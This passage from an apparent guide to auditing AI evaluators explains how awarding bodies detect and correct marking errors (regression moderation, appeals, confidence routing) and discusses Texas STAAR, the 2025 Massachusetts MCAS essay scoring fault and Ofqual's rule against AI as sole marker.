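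An AI evaluator's standard can change suddenly when its supplier or the organisation installs a new version, and the change can affect every later mark. In the table of 200 checks, a new version in early May could explain the fall on question 2. Monthly averages can obscure such a change. If the version had changed on the 20th, a one-mark drop would have lowered that month's average by only about a third of a mark. The organisation should record the version with every decision and compare results by version as well as by month.

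Human checks are also slow to reveal a change. At ten checks a week, collecting the 71 needed to detect a one-mark bias takes about seven weeks. The organisation can find a change faster by having the new version of the evaluator re-mark old answers and comparing its marks with the stored ones. If the evaluator is a language model, the organisation first has to measure how much one version's marks for the same answer vary from run to run.

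Suppose each version's marks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and the new version is half a mark more severe on every answer. By the formula above, 63 old answers give an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the organisation relied on human checks of different answers before and after the change, with a standard deviation of 3, it would need about 565 answers in each period. Comparing the versions takes no human marking, though it would need more answers if the new version raised some marks and lowered others. To find out whether the change was an improvement, people have to mark some of the answers on which the versions differ.

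Re-marking old answers also helps when the gap between human and AI marks changes for no obvious reason. If the AI now marks them differently, the evaluator has changed. If people re-mark them blind and give different marks, the human standard has drifted. If both sets of marks stay the same, the new submissions probably differ from the old ones in a way that affects the AI's marks, and the checker should read more of the recent work to find the difference.

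## Correcting marks after a failed check

A checker might re-mark 200 of the 20,000 answers an AI evaluator has marked and find that it marks too generously. She knows the right marks for those 200, but someone has to decide what to do about the other 19,800. Awarding bodies make this decision every summer, usually from much smaller samples, and have fixed rules for it.

### Accept, adjust or re-mark

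Under Cambridge OCR's 2026 rules, the outcome depends on how far the moderator's marks are from the centre's and whether the differences follow a pattern.

| What the moderator finds | What happens to the centre's marks |
|---|---|
| No difference beyond the tolerance | They stand for every candidate |
| Differences beyond the tolerance that follow a pattern | Regression adjusts them, for all candidates or for part of the mark range |
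| One extreme difference that doesn't fit the pattern (in exceptional cases, two) | That candidate is an outlier and gets the moderator's mark |
| Differences too inconsistent for a reasonable adjustment | The centre re-marks the work with guidance, or the moderator marks all of it |

If the moderator has already read everyone's work, as at a very small centre, all the candidates get the moderator's marks. Moderators don't decide on adjustments themselves, and the awarding body's staff review the cases that can't be settled by regression.

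Regression finds the straight line that best predicts the moderator's marks from the centre's. Suppose a moderator re-marks five pieces of coursework:

| Centre's mark | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator's mark | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 | 52 |

For every 10 extra marks from the centre, the moderator gives 8, so the line is

adjusted mark = 4 + 0.8 × centre's mark

A student with 55, whose work the moderator never saw, gets 4 + 0.8 × 55 = 48. A student with 25 loses only one mark, because this centre was accurate on weak work and generous on strong work.

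Real marks don't fall exactly on a line, so regression finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between its predictions and the moderator's marks. Gill (2015), in *The moderation of coursework and controlled assessment*, gives an OCR example with 15 pieces marked out of 40. Two students had 36 from their teachers. The moderator gave one of them 34 and the other 32, but both ended up with 34 because the line converts every 36 to 34. Gill defends this by arguing that the awarding body has to be fair to the students whose work nobody re-marked, and that the line gives the best estimate it has of their marks.

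The line is also statistically preferable to the moderator's own marks, because the moderator's mark for one piece contains random error, while the line draws on the whole sample. *A method of moderation of school-based assessments* recommends using adjusted marks rather than the teacher's or the moderator's, but calculating them with a structural regression line, which allows for error in both sets of marks. Ordinary regression treats the centre's marks as exact, so random errors in them flatten the line. If the standard deviation is 10 for students' true marks and 4 for the teacher's random error, the slope comes out at about 0.86 even when the centre's standard is correct. A student 20 marks above the average then loses nearly 3 marks.

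OCR applied the tolerance to the adjustment as well as to the sample. If the line would have moved no mark by more than the tolerance, the centre's marks stood. With a tolerance of 2, a centre that is 2 marks too generous throughout keeps the extra marks, while a centre that is 3 marks too generous has all 3 removed, and anyone who knows the tolerance can aim to stay inside it. An organisation with a large sample of an AI evaluator's decisions doesn't have to accept biases that fall within the tolerance. Two competent people may differ by 2 marks on one essay, but that doesn't justify leaving a well-measured bias of 2 marks in every essay.

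### What moderators change

Gill's figures from June 2012 cover 35,011 moderated sets of marks from centres. In 28% of them, at least one difference exceeded the tolerance, and OCR adjusted 22.5% of the sets. Of the 188,091 candidates at the adjusted centres, 83.4% lost marks and 5.8% gained them. The average change was a loss of 3.9 marks, or 6.7% of the maximum.

The centres' and moderators' marks correlated above 0.95 at about 82% of the adjusted centres. Most of these teachers had apparently ranked their students correctly but applied the wrong standard, an error that a straight-line adjustment can correct. OCR also had six tests for unusual adjustments, and staff reviewed any adjustment that failed one. They reviewed about 31% of the adjustments and changed 306, roughly one in seven of those reviewed.

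The correlations may make the teachers look more accurate than they are, though, because moderators see the centre's marks before deciding their own. Cuff (2017), in *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements*, interviewed ten experienced moderators from four awarding bodies just after they had moderated real work. Several started by assuming the teacher was right. One had given a piece 13 where the teacher had given 8, looked again, and changed the mark to bring it within tolerance. Another wanted to cut a 35 to 31 but settled on 33, level with the next student, to avoid disturbing the teacher's rank order. A principal moderator told Cuff that less experienced colleagues do change marks but hesitate to take off 10 and may take off 4 instead.

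Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but any such caution makes the adjustment too small. If the moderator in the example above had moved only halfway from the centre's marks to her own opinion, her marks would have been 20, 29, 38, 47 and 56. The regression line would then give the student with 55 a mark of 51.5 instead of 48. Regression can't correct for this caution, which is one more reason to calculate an AI evaluator's adjustment only from marks that people gave blind.

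### Letting exam results set the adjustment

Some countries adjust coursework without anyone re-reading it. In statistical moderation, a school's coursework marks take their average, and often their spread, from the same students' exam marks. The commonest formula is

adjusted mark = exam average + (exam spread ÷ coursework spread) × (coursework mark − coursework average)

where all the averages and spreads are the school's own. Students keep their coursework order within the school, but the level of the marks comes entirely from the exam.

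Researchers at Cambridge applied seven versions of this idea to the June 2015 results of three OCR GCSEs. On a scale of 0 to 100, most versions lowered coursework marks by an average of about 24 in two subjects and about 7 in the third. Many students' grades would have changed even after the researchers reset the grade boundaries to keep the overall distribution the same. The researchers couldn't say which set of marks was more accurate, since nobody knew the correct marks.

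An obvious weakness of the method is that a student's mark depends on her classmates. In one illustration, the three weakest of 12 students drop out of the course. Nobody else's work changes, but the next weakest student's adjusted coursework mark falls from 28 to 12, and the strongest student's rises from 66 to 75. The method also assumes that no school is better at coursework than at exams. That is a strong assumption, because the correlation between the two sets of marks within a school averaged only 0.46 to 0.62.

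An organisation could treat an AI evaluator the same way, for example by adjusting its essay marks to match each class's multiple-choice results. This would need no human marking, but it would erase any real difference between how well a class writes essays and how well it answers multiple-choice questions. A mismatch with another test is therefore better used as a reason to have humans check the essay marks than as the basis for correcting them.

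### One bad mark in an AI evaluator's sample

Regression gives a very different result when the errors are few and large. Suppose a checker marks five answers, each out of 60, and agrees exactly with the AI evaluator on four of them. The AI gave the fifth answer 60 when it deserved 20.

| AI's mark | Checker's mark | Mark from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 32 |
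| 50 | 50 | 34 |
| 60 | 20 | 36 |

The line is 24 + 0.2 × the AI's mark. It lowers an honest 50 to 34 and raises an honest 20 to 28. The answer that the AI overmarked still gets 36, which is 16 more than it deserves and more than any other answer gets.

OCR's tests would have sent this adjustment to staff for review. They did so if, for instance, the correlation was below 0.75 (here it is 0.24), only one mark was outside the tolerance, or the line differed from the moderator's mark for any piece by more than a tenth of the maximum. Staff could then treat the fifth answer as an outlier, give it 20 and leave the other marks alone. Gill notes that they were not normally supposed to exclude a candidate if doing so cancelled the whole adjustment, as it would here. Presumably this was to stop a centre from escaping an adjustment because someone had dismissed the only evidence against it.

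The outlier rule makes sense for a school. One of Cuff's moderators suggested that a teacher who gets a single piece badly wrong may not have been concentrating, and such a lapse is weak evidence of how the teacher marked the other pieces. If the school has 30 candidates and the moderator has read 15, there also can't be many more such mistakes left.

An AI evaluator's bad mark is more likely to have a cause that recurs. If 25 random checks from 10,000 decisions find one answer like this, the best estimate is that about 400 of the 10,000 are wrong in the same way, with a 95% range of about 10 to 2,000, and the outlier rule corrects only one of them. Before anyone sets the case aside, someone has to find out which feature of the answer led the evaluator to give it 60, and then look for other answers with that feature.

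### Rescaling, re-marking and withdrawing

Rescaling with a line suits a general bias, where the evaluator is too generous or too severe in much the same way with every kind of answer. Any line that slopes upwards keeps the evaluator's order, so it can't repair a wrong one. Marker C gave three extra marks to long answers, and regression on C's five marks gives 2.25 + 0.75 × C's mark. This line offsets the extra marks partly by lowering the marks of short answers. Answer 2, a long one worth 11, comes down from 14 to 12.75. But answer 3, a short one worth 12 that C had marked correctly, drops to 11.25 and stays behind answer 2, and answer 4 loses a mark and a half that it deserved.

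A fresh sample is best for deciding the size of the adjustment, because a sample that fails the check tends to overstate the lean. Suppose the true lean is half a mark, differences on individual answers have a standard deviation of 3, and a checker tests 71 answers. Only samples that show a lean above 0.7 marks will fail the check. Those samples show a lean of about 0.9 marks on average, so an adjustment based on one would typically be nearly twice as large as it should be.

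A new standard also needs a starting date. Pearson introduced a second GCSE in English language in 2022 and failed to manage the risk that its grading would not match the original's. In summer 2024 the two came into line, and students received results that were correct but lower than they expected. Ofqual fined Pearson £750,000 over the case in 2025. If an organisation rescales its AI evaluator's marks only for new submissions, earlier ones stay on the old standard. When old and new submissions compete for the same places or prizes, the organisation has to rescale the old marks too.

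When the fault affects one class of answers, people should re-mark that class. This works only if a computer can find the class by searching for a feature such as the question, length, language or evaluator version. If 500 of 10,000 answers have the feature and each takes ten minutes to re-mark, the job takes about 83 hours. Adding a fixed number of marks to the whole class is quicker, but it is safe only if the error is nearly the same size throughout, and it is hard to defend when the class is a group of people. For example, if an evaluator deducts an average of 3 marks from second-language writers, the organisation could add 3 marks to each of their scores, but some may have lost 6 marks and others none.

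The remaining option is to withdraw the evaluator. This is right when the errors follow no describable pattern, when each fresh sample turns up a new kind of fault, or when the affected class is so large that re-marking it takes as much work as starting again. Awarding bodies do the equivalent when they have all of a centre's work re-marked. They can also cancel results. In 2023, impostors took Pearson's online English test for some candidates. No adjustment could have shown what the real candidates would have scored, and Pearson revoked 9,910 results.

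### Correcting an average

Sometimes only the average mark needs to be right, not each individual mark. A company may want to know what share of an AI model's answers are acceptable, or whether this month's model does better than last month's. A few human marks can then correct the average of many AI marks.

The simplest form of prediction-powered inference corrects the AI's average mark using a random sample of answers that people also mark. The organisation works out the average gap in the sample, the human mark minus the AI's, and adds it to the AI's average across all the answers. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers an average of 62 out of 100, and the human marks on a random sample of 200 are 3 lower on average. The corrected average is 59. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the corrected average is 6/√200, or about 0.4 marks.

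If the organisation had used only the 200 human marks, the error would depend on how much the marks vary. With a standard deviation of 15, it would be 15/√200, or about 1.1 marks. People would have to mark more than 1,100 answers to match the combined method. The combined method works even if the AI is biased, because the human sample removes that bias from the average, but the AI's marks must rise and fall with the human ones. The sample must also be random, and any bias in the human marks stays in the result. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of its AI research that Claude led is an average of this kind, and human ratings of a random sample of the work could correct it.

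The method doesn't show whether any single mark is right. After everyone loses 3 marks in this example, about a third of the answers are still more than 6 marks away from what a person would give them. For the five answers in the earlier table, the AI's average was 40 and the checker's was 32. The fitted line also averages 32, but it makes three correct marks wrong and leaves the bad one much too high. An organisation can therefore publish an accurate average and still need to correct many people's marks.

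### Appeals as a second search

The people whose work was marked can also look for errors, and they have a strong motive to do so. In England, a school can ask for a clerical re-check, which covers missed pages and wrong totals, or a review of marking. JCQ's *Post-Results Services* (2026) tells reviewers not to re-mark the script but to correct administrative errors, wrong decisions on questions with a right answer, and marks that no reasonable examiner could have given. A harsh but defensible mark stands, so the marks given by Marker B, who takes about a mark off every answer, might survive every appeal on an essay question. Appeals are therefore a poor way to detect a marker who is slightly harsh throughout.

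They do find many other errors. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers about 6.5 million grades from summer 2025. Schools challenged 4.6% of them, and 1.1% of all grades (about 73,000) changed.

Appeals can also expose faults that the awarding body's own checks could not have found. In 2017 and 2018, Pearson issued 8,361 certificates that left out the words "Short Course", so a shortened GCSE looked like a full one. According to Ofqual's *Regulatory actions against Pearson*, Pearson was checking a sample of its certificates for errors, but the sample didn't include any for students who had taken only short courses. A centre noticed the error in October 2018, and Pearson recovered 96% of that year's certificates but only 38% of those from 2017.

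A complaint is most useful when the organisation treats it as evidence about other people's marks. JCQ asks schools that are worried about an exam to submit all their requests early, so that the awarding body can review the overall quality of marking and start an investigation. Otherwise, faults can go unnoticed, as they did for two years in the IELTS case, even though candidates could request enquiries throughout.

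### Why generous marks go unchallenged

A student whose mark is too high has no reason to complain. A rival who lost out to her might, but he can't see her script, and a review of marking requires her written consent. Chauncy School's *Post-results services (PRS)* (2026) lists fees of about £45 to £68 for a review of one paper. AQA waives its fee if the subject grade changes, but warns that grades can go down. Some schools also screen requests. Bishop Luffa School's *Summer 2026 Post-Results Services* (2026) reserves the right not to submit a request if the student's grade could fall.

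The direction of the changes therefore depends heavily on who chose the work to look at.

| Check | Who chose what to check | Share of changes that were downward |
|---|---|---|
| OCR coursework marks, 2012 | Awarding body | 93% |
| Teachers' grades, 2021 | Awarding bodies | 92% |
| GCSE marks after a review, 2025 | Students and schools | 30% |
| GCSE grades after a review, 2025 | Students and schools | 0.4% |

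The 2021 figure comes from the year teachers' grades replaced exams. Booth reported in *Just 195 of 5.7m teacher grades changed after exam board reviews* that the awarding bodies changed 195 grades and lowered 179 of them. Teachers, unlike examiners, have a reason to be generous to their own students, which explains part of the contrast with the reviews. But it can't explain the gap between the last two rows, which describe the same reviews.

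Students tend to challenge a grade when they have just missed the next one up. A quarter of the challenged GCSE grades were 3s, one below the grade 4 that many courses and jobs require. If a student is one mark short of a 4, gaining a mark changes her grade but losing one doesn't. Even though people chose which marks to challenge in the hope of an increase, 30% of the mark changes were reductions. Marks that are too high must therefore be common, and they are probably a larger share of the errors in the 97% of exam papers and coursework that nobody asked to have reviewed.

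Relying on appeals can also make the final results lenient, even if the evaluator is neutral. Suppose an AI evaluator makes 1,000 pass-or-fail decisions, wrongly failing 50 people and wrongly passing 50. If half of those it wrongly failed appeal and win, 25 wrong fails and 50 wrong passes remain. Two-thirds of the mistakes left are then wrong passes. To balance this, the organisation has to check a sample of passes and high marks itself. When an AI evaluator's scores are used to train another model, nobody appeals, so the organisation can find mistakes only by sampling.

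### Appealing against an AI's mark

A review is worth little if the reviewer is defending her own work. Since 2016, Ofqual has required reviewers to have taken no part in the original marking. Pearson broke this rule in an estimated 46,797 reviews between 2016 and 2019, about 9% of its total. About 97% of these concerned single anonymous answers rather than whole scripts. When Pearson repeated a sample of the 2019 reviews with new reviewers, the grades agreed in 99.5% of cases. That suggests little harm to results, although one answer seldom decides a grade and the data for the earlier years no longer existed. Ofqual accepted in its *Notice of monetary penalty* (2022) that there was no evidence of a wrong outcome, but it still fined Pearson £1.2 million. Pearson had missed chances to find the problem, and Ofqual judged that reviews by the original examiners make the process look unfair and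 damage public confidence, whatever their effect on results.

By this standard, the reviewer has to be a person, or at least a different system whose errors people have measured. Running the same AI evaluator again doesn't count as a review because it would repeat any systematic error.

In evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee in January 2026, published in *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, called it a principle of natural justice that a student can ask a different human being to look at a disputed mark. If that person decides that an AI got the mark wrong, he asked, what does that mean for all the other candidates the same algorithms marked, including those who never asked for a review? He gave this as one reason for not letting AI be the sole marker. Better AI wouldn't remove the problem,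 because even a very accurate evaluator will sometimes have a mark overturned on appeal.

Awarding bodies already face a smaller version of this problem. When a review shows that an examiner misunderstood a question, they can recheck that examiner's other scripts. The same approach works for an AI evaluator if someone can say what went wrong. Suppose an appeal shows that the AI ignored part of an answer because the student had continued it on an extra page, and 3,000 of 100,000 scripts have extra pages. People re-mark a random 100 of the 3,000. If 40 of those students lost marks this way, all 3,000 scripts need re-marking, whether or not anyone complained. If none did, the fault probably affects less than 3% of scripts with extra pages, and people should then find out what else was unusual about the appealed script.

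The organisation can also repair the evaluator, run it again on all 100,000 scripts and list every mark that changes, which no awarding body could do with a human examiner. Before anyone receives a new result, people should check random samples of both the changed and the unchanged marks, because the repair may have missed some affected scripts. The rerun can identify marks that were too generous as well as those that were too harsh, so the organisation has to decide in advance whether it will lower marks it has already issued. Ofqual pressed Cambridge English to correct IELTS results in both directions, while JCQ's rules protect students' grades in a review of moderation, which the school can request without the students' consent.

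## Checks in testing programmes where a machine gives the mark

Several American states already issue essay marks that no person has looked at. People also read some of the answers, but states select those answers in different ways, and checks under one selection rule can miss a fault that checks under another would find.

### Five ways to combine machine and human marking

Williamson lists five arrangements from 2025 guidelines by the International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP), and each leaves something unchecked.

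| Arrangement | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|
| A machine marks everything, with no human review | Every mark, unless someone complains |
| A machine marks everything, and people review some of its marks | The marks outside the reviewed part |
| A machine marks most answers, and people mark the ones it passes on | Every mark that the machine doesn't pass on |
| A machine and a person both mark every answer | Mistakes that both of them make |
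| People mark everything | Any answer that only one person reads |

Checking a sample of a machine's marks may take people as many hours as marking the answers it refers to them. But reviewers can choose their sample at random, whereas the machine's own output determines which answers it refers.

The most thorough arrangement that uses a machine is to have both a machine and a person mark every answer. Williamson describes three versions from a 2012 framework by researchers at ETS. In the first, the human mark stands alone, and the machine's mark is used only to flag answers where the two differ widely, which go to a second person. In the second, the programme averages or adds the two marks, and answers with large gaps again go to a second person. In the third, a formula treats the human mark as one more feature of the answer and combines it with the machine's mark.

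In all three, the person can mark without seeing the machine's mark and so avoid its influence. But if the person and the machine both give 16 to an essay worth 12, nobody looks at it again. The programme also needs at least one human mark for every answer, as England's exams do now, so it won't need fewer markers, though its marks may be more accurate.

### How Texas selects answers for people

Texas redesigned its STAAR state tests in 2023, and they now have six to seven times as many questions that need a written answer. The Austin Chronicle reported that having people score them all would cost up to $20 million more a year, and that the state's education agency put its net saving from machine scoring at about $9.8 million. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the number of temporary scorers fell from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000, but the Chronicle reported a cut of almost 10,000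 from about 15,000.

In Texas's STAAR tests, an automated scoring engine trained on answers scored by people now gives the first score to every English-language answer. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires trained people to score at least a quarter of these answers as well. Only people score the Spanish-language tests.

In spring 2024 the engine scored nearly 9.7 million answers in reading and writing. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the reasons why people scored 28% of them too:

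| Why the answer went to a person | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 634,980 (9.8%) | 291,526 (9.0%) |
| Unusual answer or unusual score | 103,508 (1.6%) | 118,963 (3.7%) |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 (16.3%) | 531,613 (16.5%) |
| All reasons | 1,795,422 (27.8%) | 942,102 (29.2%) |

The human scorers don't see the engine's score, so this is blind second marking, and the human score becomes the student's final score. The random sample is meant to measure how well the engine works. A few days after the tests closed, the developers also retrained the engine on part of this sample to reflect how students had written that spring, then rescored every answer.

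Some essays never reach this stage because fixed rules give a zero to any that are blank, have eight words or fewer, or largely copy the passage or the question. About 10% of essays, or roughly 320,000, got an automatic zero for reasons like these, and in grade 3 it was nearly 16%. No person scores these essays, and the random draw skips them, so it covers 9% of all essays rather than 10%.

Most of these zeros are surely right, but simple computer marking can fail too, as it did in IELTS. The Texas Tribune reported that in a later annual review, Texas experts rescored answers typed as a number, word or phrase, which the engine doesn't handle. Nine schools and five districts got higher ratings as a result. Checking the automatic zeros would take little work. If 300 random checks found no faults, at most about 1% of the zeros, or 3,200 essays, would be wrong.

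### What the random sample found

On the short answers in the random sample, the engine's score matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, compared with 84.8% for two people scoring the same answer. Essays get one score out of 4 for language conventions and another out of 6 for ideas. The engine matched the human essay scores exactly between 49% and 61% of the time, and differed by two points or more 7% to 13% of the time. The Texas Education Agency had no exact human equivalent for these rates, because each essay score is a total of two scorers' marks. On the individual marks, the engine and a person agreed about as often as two people did.

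Neither of the agency's tests of the retrained engine was ideal. The random sample included answers that the developers had used for retraining. They held some answers back for the other test, but most were ones on which two scorers had agreed, and those are probably easier to score.

The agency accepts an engine whose exact agreement with human markers is up to 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two human markers. It also allows the engine's average score to differ from the human average by up to 0.15 standard deviations. One grade 3 reading question, worth 2 points, came close to the limit on average scores. Human markers gave the sampled answers an average of 0.81 points, and the engine gave them 0.91. The sample had more than 34,000 answers, so chance can't explain the gap.

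The human score is final, so children whose answers to that question were randomly sent to a person got a tenth of a point less, on average, than the engine would have given them. People scored 37% of all answers to the question. Williamson warns that when people mark only some of the answers, students face slightly different standards. The agency had measured the difference precisely and could have corrected it, even though it was within the limit.

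School districts have drawn stronger conclusions from their own rescores. Dallas had people rescore thousands of answers, and about a third of the scores went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A court did not find this evidence persuasive, and its chief justice wrote that such questions don't lend themselves to precise scores.

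He had a good point. In the state's random sample, people and the engine disagreed on 39% to 51% of essay scores, though their averages were close. If about half of those disagreements go upwards, a fifth to a quarter of scores would rise on rescoring even if the essays were chosen at random. Districts naturally choose the scores that look too low. A better test would have people blindly rescore two random samples, one originally scored by the engine and the other by people. The districts had also complained about the number of zeros on essays, and the state's random sample can't show whether there were too many automatic zeros.

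### Routing by confidence

In the Texas system, a statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score for each answer is to match a human's. The model bases this estimate on the pattern of the engine's outputs, and was trained on earlier answers scored by both the engine and a human. If the engine's outputs give a 2 and a 3 almost equal probability, confidence is low and the answer goes to a person. The agency describes many low-confidence answers as lying on the border between two scores.

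Having people re-mark the answers on which the engine is least confident is an efficient way to correct marks. Suppose an engine marks 100,000 answers and gets 5,000 wrong, and 4,000 of those mistakes are among the 10,000 answers with the lowest confidence. If people mark those 10,000 correctly, they remove 80% of the mistakes. If they marked a random 10,000, they would remove only about 10%.

The other 1,000 mistakes are among the 90,000 answers with higher confidence, where nobody will see them. Marking more of the low-confidence answers gives no information about these mistakes. But if people also mark 300 answers drawn at random from the 90,000, they have a better than 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

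High-confidence mistakes can be large, whereas a low-confidence score on the border between 2 and 3 may be only one point out. If a software fault cuts off most of an essay, the engine may give it a very low score with high confidence, because what remains looks like a typical very short essay. An engine that has learned to reward length may also give a long, weak essay a high score with high confidence.

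The Texas Education Agency found that the engine did badly on low-confidence answers and took this as a sign that the routing works. This result shows that the routing finds difficult answers, but the agency needs the random sample to find out how accurate the remaining scores are. It should also separate that sample by confidence, because the sample includes some low-confidence answers, for which the engine's score never counts. For example, if the engine agreed with people on 87% of a random sample but on only 60% of the tenth with the lowest confidence, its agreement on the rest, where its score would normally stand, would be (0.87 − 0.1 × 0.60) ÷ 0.9, or 90%.

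Confidence estimates also depend on new answers resembling the old ones. Williamson notes that the confidence measures of current AI models don't necessarily reflect their accuracy in real use. New Hampshire avoided one version of this problem. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), people usually scored between 15% and 25% of the state's essays, but in 2024 the state went back to human scoring because the engine hadn't yet been trained on its new writing questions. Changes in how students write are harder to notice. Hao (2026), a director of research at ETS, explains in *AI-assisted Writing* that writing with AI tools challenges the assumptions behind existing scoring systems.

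The overall share of a programme's answers that people score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The newsletter ClassCloud reported that the contractor for New Jersey's new adaptive tests expected people to score about 25% of answers. If those were all low-confidence or unusual answers, the state would have no direct evidence about the machine's marks on the other 75%. Having people score a random sample of even 1% of all answers would provide a good deal of that evidence.

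### The Massachusetts essay error

In the MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests, a machine scores each essay in grades 3 to 8 and people score 10% of the essays as a check, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education. In grade 10, a machine and a person both score every essay.

In July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, read three of them. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports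 that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, across 145 districts. The state education department also said that an average of one or two students were affected per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten essays per district.

The state has described the cause only as a temporary technical issue, so it isn't clear what went wrong inside the system. It's also unclear why the 10% check didn't reveal the problem first. With about 1 essay in 540 affected, 1,600 random checks would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, and the state probably made tens of thousands of checks. If the affected essays were in grades 3 to 8 and the checks were random, people should have scored about 140 of those essays.

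The fault may have changed the scores after the check, or affected a step that the check bypassed. Or the data may have shown large gaps between human and machine scores that nobody looked at individually. Suppose people and the machine normally give exactly the same score to 60% of essays. Among 75,000 checks, 140 badly wrong scores would lower that to about 59.9%, too small a drop to notice. A list of every essay that the machine scored 0 and a person scored 5 or more would have been much more revealing, and probably short. Since the fault was temporary, comparing the scores batch by batch might also have exposed it. Cognia re-examined the score distributions of randomly selected batches, but only after the complaint.

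Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% of essays may not be enough for the accuracy that such tests need, but it was far more than enough to find a fault of this size. Checking 20% would have corrected more scores directly, but four in five affected students would still have kept a wrong score unless someone noticed the pattern and traced the rest.

The state deserves credit for the step that worked, which is sending preliminary results to districts and giving them time to report problems before the final reports go out in the autumn. Teachers know their students' work, so they can recognise an implausible score without waiting for a family to complain. But they are less likely to report a score that is too high than one that is too low.

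### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

Most of these scores would break the rules in England, where Ofqual told awarding bodies in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Part of the reason, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains, is that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". In its policy paper, Ofqual (2024) added the precautionary reason that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. Ofqual was open to AI that supports human marking or checks its quality.

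Ofqual updated the paper in July 2026 but said "our regulatory approach remains the same" in a notice that BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces. The summary of the new version puts more emphasis on Ofqual's plans to enable safe innovation and growth.

Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, makes the fullest public case for the rule in *Ofqual boss* (2026). He argues that even experts can't easily explain why a current AI system gave a particular mark, that accuracy can vary between demographic groups, and that students must be able to challenge their marks. He adds that a technically perfect system would still fail if people didn't understand it or know who was responsible for its mistakes.

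These arguments differ in strength. Unequal treatment of groups is a serious risk, and Bauckham cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm seemed to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. But a programme can measure such differences by comparing human and machine marks, so this is a better argument for testing AI markers than for excluding them. A programme can also keep the right to challenge a mark when a machine gives it. In Texas, a parent or district can pay for a person to rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. This doesn't answer Bauckham's question to MPs about what happens to everyone else's marks when one challenge succeeds.

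The argument from trust is the hardest to answer with data, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. Exam results are worth something only if universities and employers accept them, so a regulator has good reason to care about trust for its own sake. But public trust can change, and it depends partly on how well people believe the present system works.

The e-Assessment Association, whose members include technology providers, wants the sector to move faster. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, it argues that human markers get tired, drift and disagree, and that AI should be judged on whether it can improve assessment rather than on whether it is perfect. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of answers, with low-confidence answers going to people.

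The 91% agreement figure is hard to judge without knowing what the answers were. It would be lower than human examiners in England achieve in physics, but far higher than in English. We would also need to know whether the figure includes the low-confidence answers, and whether anyone checked a random sample of the others.

There is also commercial pressure to adopt AI marking. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's rules seem to allow. RM sells an assessment platform and is adding AI marking to it.

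### Whether machines face a higher standard

*More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a 2026 speech in which Bauckham accepted that AI can cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, but objected that in marking it "makes mistakes, it hallucinates, and it reflects biases". Human markers also make mistakes and have biases, and Williamson acknowledges that researchers don't completely understand how people arrive at marks either. An objection to AI marking based on its mistakes therefore needs to compare the number and kinds of mistakes that AI and human markers make.

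Bias is the strongest reason for treating machines and human examiners differently, because one machine's bias adds up over a paper, while the biases of several examiners partly cancel out. Suppose ten examiners each mark one question on a second-language writer's paper, and their biases for or against such writers average zero, with a standard deviation of one mark. The student's total is then typically out by about 3.2 marks. A machine that marked all ten questions would have to keep its bias below about a third of a mark per question to do no more harm. Applying the same standard to the student's result therefore requires a stricter limit on the machine's bias on each question. If the examiners share a prejudice, though, their biases don't cancel out, and the machine's limit can be looser.

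With the same test and spread of differences as in the earlier examples, a checker needs about 700 answers by second-language writers to detect a bias of a third of a mark, ten times as many as for a bias of one mark. But she has only one machine to check, whereas giving each of OCR's 14,000 examiners just 25 checks would take 350,000 checks. A stricter limit on bias is therefore practical for a machine, although she has to repeat the test after each update and for each kind of question.

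The association has a better case when it asks for a way to move from policy to practice. Ofqual's definition requires a person, so an AI could not meet it however accurate its marking was. Yet the 2024 policy also called for more evidence before Ofqual could accept AI as a sole marker. Williamson notes that there is no consensus on how much evidence would be enough when people check only a sample of an AI's marks, and the association doesn't propose a threshold.

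Texas has at least published its limits, but they would be a poor model for a regulator that applied them only to the overall results. If essay scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit of 0.15 standard deviations allows an average gap of 0.3 points. An engine that took one point off every essay by a tenth of the students would move the overall average by 0.1 points and stay well within the limit. The Texas agency therefore also reports the engine's agreement and average gap separately for groups that include boys and girls, Black, Latino and White students, and students who are still learning English.

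## How deliberate attacks defeat checks designed for honest error

Awarding bodies built most of their checks for examiners who are trying to mark correctly. Coursework is a partial exception, because teachers mark their own students and have an interest in the result. GCSE English in 2012 is a well-documented case of that interest undermining moderation.

### Marking up to the tolerance

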